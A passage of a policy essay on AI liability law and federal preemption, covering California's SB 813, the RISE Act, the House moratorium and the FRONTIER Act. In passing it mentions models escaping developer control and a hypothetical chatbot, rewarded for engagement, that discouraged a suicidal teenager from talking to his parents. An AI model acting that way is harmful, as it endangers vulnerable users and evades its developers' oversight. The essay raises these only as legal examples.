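More importantly, the study measured the cost of complying with regulations, not exposure to tort claims. A startup pays a lawyer to update its privacy policy whether or not it has harmed anyone. Under a liability law, its costs would be damages, legal defence and insurance, which would depend heavily on how often its product hurt people. The 2025 Rhode Island bill would have added almost nothing for a company with $55,000 a month, since it covered only developers of very expensive models, but the 2026 version could add more. One lawsuit could cost far more than $6,000 to defend, so a study of litigation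 costs might support Frazier's worry about small companies better than the privacy study.

Frazier told Gooden that adding laws can also make users less safe, because many startups have no general counsel and don't know which rules to follow. The prepared testimony, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), recommended that states write sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and require reviews of whether laws work. Frazier also suggested starting with measures unlikely to affect the AI tools themselves, such as AI literacy programmes and standards for what the state buys. These are sensible ways to limit bad regulation, but none of them would compensate the phishing victim.

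### How California's shield disappeared

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The state attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. The law firm Pillsbury called the idea a "certification shield".

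The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a milder version, which would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption would have applied in suits over personal injury or property damage if the model was certified when the injury happened. Certifying bodies would have needed plans for particular dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control, and could have withdrawn certificates. The presumption would have helped developers less than immunity, partly because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness.

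The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no liability shield. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer is audited under one of the identified standards and someone later sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

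The final law partly addresses Frazier's concern about the shortage of auditors by setting up a way to recognise competent ones. But it removed the main reason for a developer to pay for an audit.

### The RISE Act and the case for an exchange

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity for errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model specification, from which it could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses.

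The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. It would lose its immunity if a missed update caused a later injury. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, but a careless developer would keep it, even against state-law claims. Plaintiffs could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

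| Proposal | What the developer gets | What it must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Civil immunity | Have the model certified | A private body chosen by the attorney general |
| SB 813, milder version | A presumption of reasonable care | Have the model certified | A private body chosen by the attorney general |
| SB 813 as signed | Evidence to use in court | Nothing, as audits are voluntary | An auditor, if the developer hires one |
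| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publish and update safety documents | Nobody in advance, though a court could later |

The main argument for such an exchange is that it lets companies know in advance what they must do to avoid a ruinous judgment and gives the public testing or disclosure before an injury, both of which lawsuits alone provide poorly. It could also ease the problem that troubles Ramakrishnan, since developers have less reason to avoid investigating their own models if the results will help protect them from liability.

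But the victim gives up a claim and may get nothing in return. Suppose a medical AI recommends a dangerous dose, and a doctor reasonably relies on it. Under the RISE Act, the developer is immune if its documents were in order. The doctor was not negligent either, so the injured patient may have nobody to sue. The Act would therefore create the kind of gap that S0358 was meant to close. It would also reward a developer for describing its product's dangers, whether or not the developer reduces them.

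A certificate at least requires someone to look at the model, but full immunity weakens the incentive to do better than the standard. The invented agent from the previous section still causes $2 million of expected harm after its developer installs the required safeguard. If the developer then found a $500,000 fix that would halve the remaining harm, skipping it would be negligent under ordinary tort law, but a developer with immunity would save money by skipping it. Weil similarly complains that prescriptive regulation gives companies little reason to exceed the requirements. Immunity that lapsed when a developer ignored a new danger would reduce this problem, but a court would then have to decide whether the developer had responded well enough, which would remove much of the promised certainty.

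Frazier has been less definite about this exchange than about state regulation. The AI Frontiers essay gives SB 813 as an example of how state law could encourage companies to invest in meeting safety standards, but does not call for adopting it. Frazier's written testimony three months later does not discuss liability, safe harbors or insurance. The August 2026 proposal for private testing bodies resembles only the checking half of SB 813. These works are therefore not enough evidence to count Frazier as a supporter of liability shields.

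The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, its 2026 model bill for states, makes the opposite choice. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so companies could no longer argue that a chatbot falls outside products liability. Plaintiffs would still have to show that a model was defective. A victim could collect the full award from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to divide the cost among themselves. Developers would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. An audit under the final version of California's SB 813 doesn't settle a lawsuit either.

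## Choosing which lawsuits survive federal preemption

Congress can preempt any of these state bills, and if it words the statute the right way, it can also preempt lawsuits like Megan Garcia's. Frazier has proposed a rule for which state laws Congress should preempt, but he designed it with state regulations in mind, and it is harder to apply to tort suits.

### Frazier's line between development and use

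In the September 2025 written testimony, Frazier proposed a "clear rule of decision" under which Congress would govern how labs develop frontier models and states would govern how people use them within their borders. A state could decide how its schools or hospitals use a chatbot, for example, but not how the lab trains it. Frazier would also encourage states to police unfair and deceptive practices.

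The practical reason is that labs can't do a separate training run for each of the fifty states, since each run may last several months. If one state changes how a lab trains its model, everyone in the country gets the changed model. Frazier also argues from the Constitution that a state's authority ends at its border, so Californians shouldn't make rules for Texans, who have no vote in California.

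The practical reason is stronger. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Frazier replies that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules is a different product. The difference is real, but it may not persuade a court to strike down a state AI law. Congress doesn't need that argument, because it can preempt state law under its power over interstate commerce. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* similarly argues that AI's interstate character explains why Congress can regulate it but doesn't explain why states can't.

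Frazier also suggested that Congress let non-residents challenge state AI laws that reach beyond the state's borders. A Texan could then contest a California training rule without waiting for a lab to sue. In federal court, the Texan would still need to show a concrete injury, which would be difficult if the complaint was that a model might have been better or been released sooner without the rule.

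California's SB 53, which requires safety disclosures from frontier developers, was not yet law at the time. Frazier called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development and praised its disclosures, its whistleblower protections and its provision for revisiting definitions. Frazier would still have preferred these measures in federal law.

Some opponents of broad preemption accept part of this reasoning. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, testified that states should lead, particularly on AI deployment. Representative Ted Lieu asked him how a company could cope if one state required tests in 27 areas and another in 35. Richards agreed that this would be very challenging and said he would welcome a reasonable federal statute.

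### Whether common law survives

The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, asked Frazier whether common law would remain a tool of the states unless Congress expressly overrode it. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Frazier answered, "That is correct, absent very clear language, yes." Issa said the law had needed no major changes when people began to injure each other with horses and then with cars, and Frazier agreed. Frazier was describing what the law presumes and did not say whether Congress should preserve every common-law claim.

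Representative Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had described the opposite presumption, that if Congress preempts state AI laws, it also preempts common law unless the legislation explicitly provides otherwise. He relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The patient and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York common law. But federal regulators had approved the catheter, and a federal statute barred states from imposing any different safety "requirement" on such devices.

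The Court ruled 8–1 for the manufacturer. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a reference to a state's "requirements" normally includes its common-law duties. A jury that can make a company pay damages because its catheter should have been safer is in effect requiring a different catheter, much as a regulation would. The Court applied this reasoning even though negligence law covers all products, not only medical devices.

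Different wording can lead to the opposite result. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a widower sued an engine maker over his wife's death in a boating accident. A federal statute barred states from enforcing a boat safety "law or regulation" that differed from federal rules. The Court allowed the suit, partly because those words most naturally mean statutes and regulations, and partly because the statute separately preserved common-law liability. Johnson's presumption holds for some statutes and Frazier's for others. Congress can remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims.

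### The House moratorium and three lawsuits

In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing many laws regulating AI for ten years. Because it covered laws about the use of AI, it did not follow Frazier's distinction between development and use. Frazier defended the idea of a moratorium in an article of 30 June 2025. According to his University of Texas School of Law faculty profile, the article compares a moratorium with the founders' decision to centralise economic regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium from the budget bill. By September, Frazier was recommending a moratorium that distinguished between development and use, calling it a "very helpful place to begin".

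The House text referred to any "law or regulation", like the statute in *Sprietsma*. But it also listed civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose on AI systems, with an exception for generally applicable laws that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the moratorium would block wrongful death cases and leave victims with no recourse. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the moratorium as preempting only state AI laws that were not generally applicable. LawAI's reading seems closer to the text, though defendants could have argued for the broader one.

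A negligence suit like Garcia's would probably have survived, because negligence law covers chatbot companies and bus companies alike. Character Technologies could have argued that no system without AI is comparable to a companion chatbot, so the exception did not apply. Even if the judge rejected that argument, Garcia would have had to pay lawyers to answer it. Richards warned that broad preemption would give technology companies a defence to raise in every case, and that courts would spend years working out its limits.

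Under the moratorium, a suit based on a statute like Rhode Island's S0358 would almost certainly have failed, because the bill singles out AI developers for strict liability. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* discusses a harder case, a 2024 statute that forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means. Its wording covers every technology, but legislators passed it because of AI, and it is unclear how a court would classify it. S0358 is harder to place on Frazier's line than under the moratorium, because the injury happens during use, but the developer pays and the bill is meant to make developers build safer models.

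Frazier's line is hardest to apply to a suit over how a lab trained its model. Suppose a Florida family alleges that a lab rewarded its chatbot during training for keeping conversations going, and that the chatbot therefore discouraged a suicidal teenager from talking to his parents. The family says the lab should have used a different reward. This design defect claim would probably have survived the moratorium, since products liability also applies to cars and toasters.

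The answer is unclear under Frazier's line. Frazier wants the law to protect people "where harms actually occur, at the point of use", and this harm occurred in a Florida home. But the alleged mistake happened in training. If the family wins, the lab may retrain the model that the whole country uses, and a Florida jury would then have caused the kind of nationwide change that Frazier doesn't want Florida's legislature to require.

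A verdict leaves the lab more choice than a training rule would. If retraining costs $80 million and the lab expects to lose $10 million in similar suits, it can pay the damages and keep the model, or add a filter for teenagers. If it expects to lose $200 million, it will probably retrain. One verdict may therefore have little effect on development, but a series could affect it as much as a statute would.

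Many ordinary safety complaints raise the same problem. Changing a model's own tendencies usually takes more training, but companies can add age checks and filters after development. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, therefore goes too far in arguing that all the core safety work happens during development. Just Security adds that some agents can adjust their own parameters during use, so development may continue after release.

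Congress could let all design defect suits proceed and accept that state juries will influence training. Or it could bar claims about training, which would protect the single national training run but might leave the Florida family with only claims about warnings, filters and age checks. Frazier does not choose between these options in his testimony.

### Preemption without a federal liability standard

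Weil objects that the moratorium would have replaced emerging state accountability with "no accountability at all", because Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws. That overstates the loss if negligence suits would have survived. But for ten years states could not have filled gaps with new statutes like S0358, and the moratorium offered victims nothing in exchange.

Representative Jamie Raskin made a similar complaint at the hearing, saying that Congress had built national rules on clean air and child labour without first overriding state laws. When asked, Richards could not think of a precedent for overriding state laws first. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which another witness cited in favour of preemption, did stop states from imposing some taxes without replacing them with a federal tax, but it was far narrower than a ban on state AI regulation. Even Issa, who favours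 light federal regulation, agreed that preemption without a solution "would not be well received".

Richards also rejected the claim that liability stifles innovation. He called negligence "the great innovation of the common law" in response to industrialisation. Car and railway companies would have complained about it, he said, but it made people confident enough to drive and take trains. The history shows that large industries can grow under negligence law, but not how much the law helped them, and it is weaker evidence about strict liability.

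In his AI Frontiers essay, Frazier asks Congress for clear and uniform rules but proposes no federal liability standard. He does not say whether a developer should pay only when it was careless, whether a chatbot is a product, or how a lab and an app maker should divide the cost. Yet his main complaint about the courts is that these questions have no settled answers. Preempting state AI statutes would not settle them, and neither would the August 2026 proposal for private testing bodies.

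Weil sees a case for federal liability rules, which Congress could combine with insurance and testing requirements. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one version, the AI LEAD Act, eleven days after Frazier testified. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers and deployers, and would displace state law only where the two conflict. Victims would have the same minimum protection in every state, but companies would probably still face different rules in different states.

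### How the 2026 proposals treat tort claims

In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended a division much like Frazier's. Under the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congress would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce generally applicable laws against developers and users. According to Just Security, this would likely preserve ordinary negligence and products liability law, as long as states do not amend that law to single out AI.

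That condition could keep a state legislature from closing gaps in its general liability law. Suppose a state's courts accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product. Normally, the legislature could respond with a statute that classifies chatbots as products, but under the framework, OpenAI could argue that federal law preempts the statute because it singles out AI. Just Security accuses the industry of opposing AI-specific laws on the ground that general law is enough, and then arguing in court that general law doesn't reach AI.

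The framework would also bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, asks where a design failure ends and a third party's conduct begins. The suits over the Florida State University shooting raise this question. It is also unclear whether "penalize" covers damages or only fines. The rule might not apply in Weil's phishing example, since the user is innocent and the agent is not a legal person.

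Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were more explicit about lawsuits in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. For three years, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that common-law remedies would survive, "including product liability claims".

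| Lawsuit | House moratorium | Frazier's line | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suit like Garcia's | Probably survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Suit under a statute like S0358 | Almost certainly fails | Unclear | Unclear, as it applies after deployment but targets developers |
| Design defect suit about training | Probably survives | Unclear | Survives |

The draft also partly addresses the objection about a vacuum, because it would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed outside organisations to assess their work. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

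Federal law may preempt some claims even when the statute has a clause preserving common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal statute had such a clause, but the Supreme Court still rejected her suit because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. A lab whose model had passed a federal assessment could try a similar argument against a claim that it should have trained the model differently. Congress could prevent this by stating that the assessment is only a minimum.

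In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors had narrowed its preemption of state law, according to Capitol Releases. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A single death like Sewell Setzer's is far below that threshold. The bill would also give the licensed assessors broad immunity from suit, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Someone hurt in a disaster might be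 unable to sue an assessor that had only been careless.

Other members of Congress want more lawsuits. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when people misuse the models. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

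Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September 2026. The bill would override state AI laws, let the government block the release of unsafe models and create a duty of care requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not yet published any text, and Congress could leave enforcement of that duty to the government or also let injured people sue over it.
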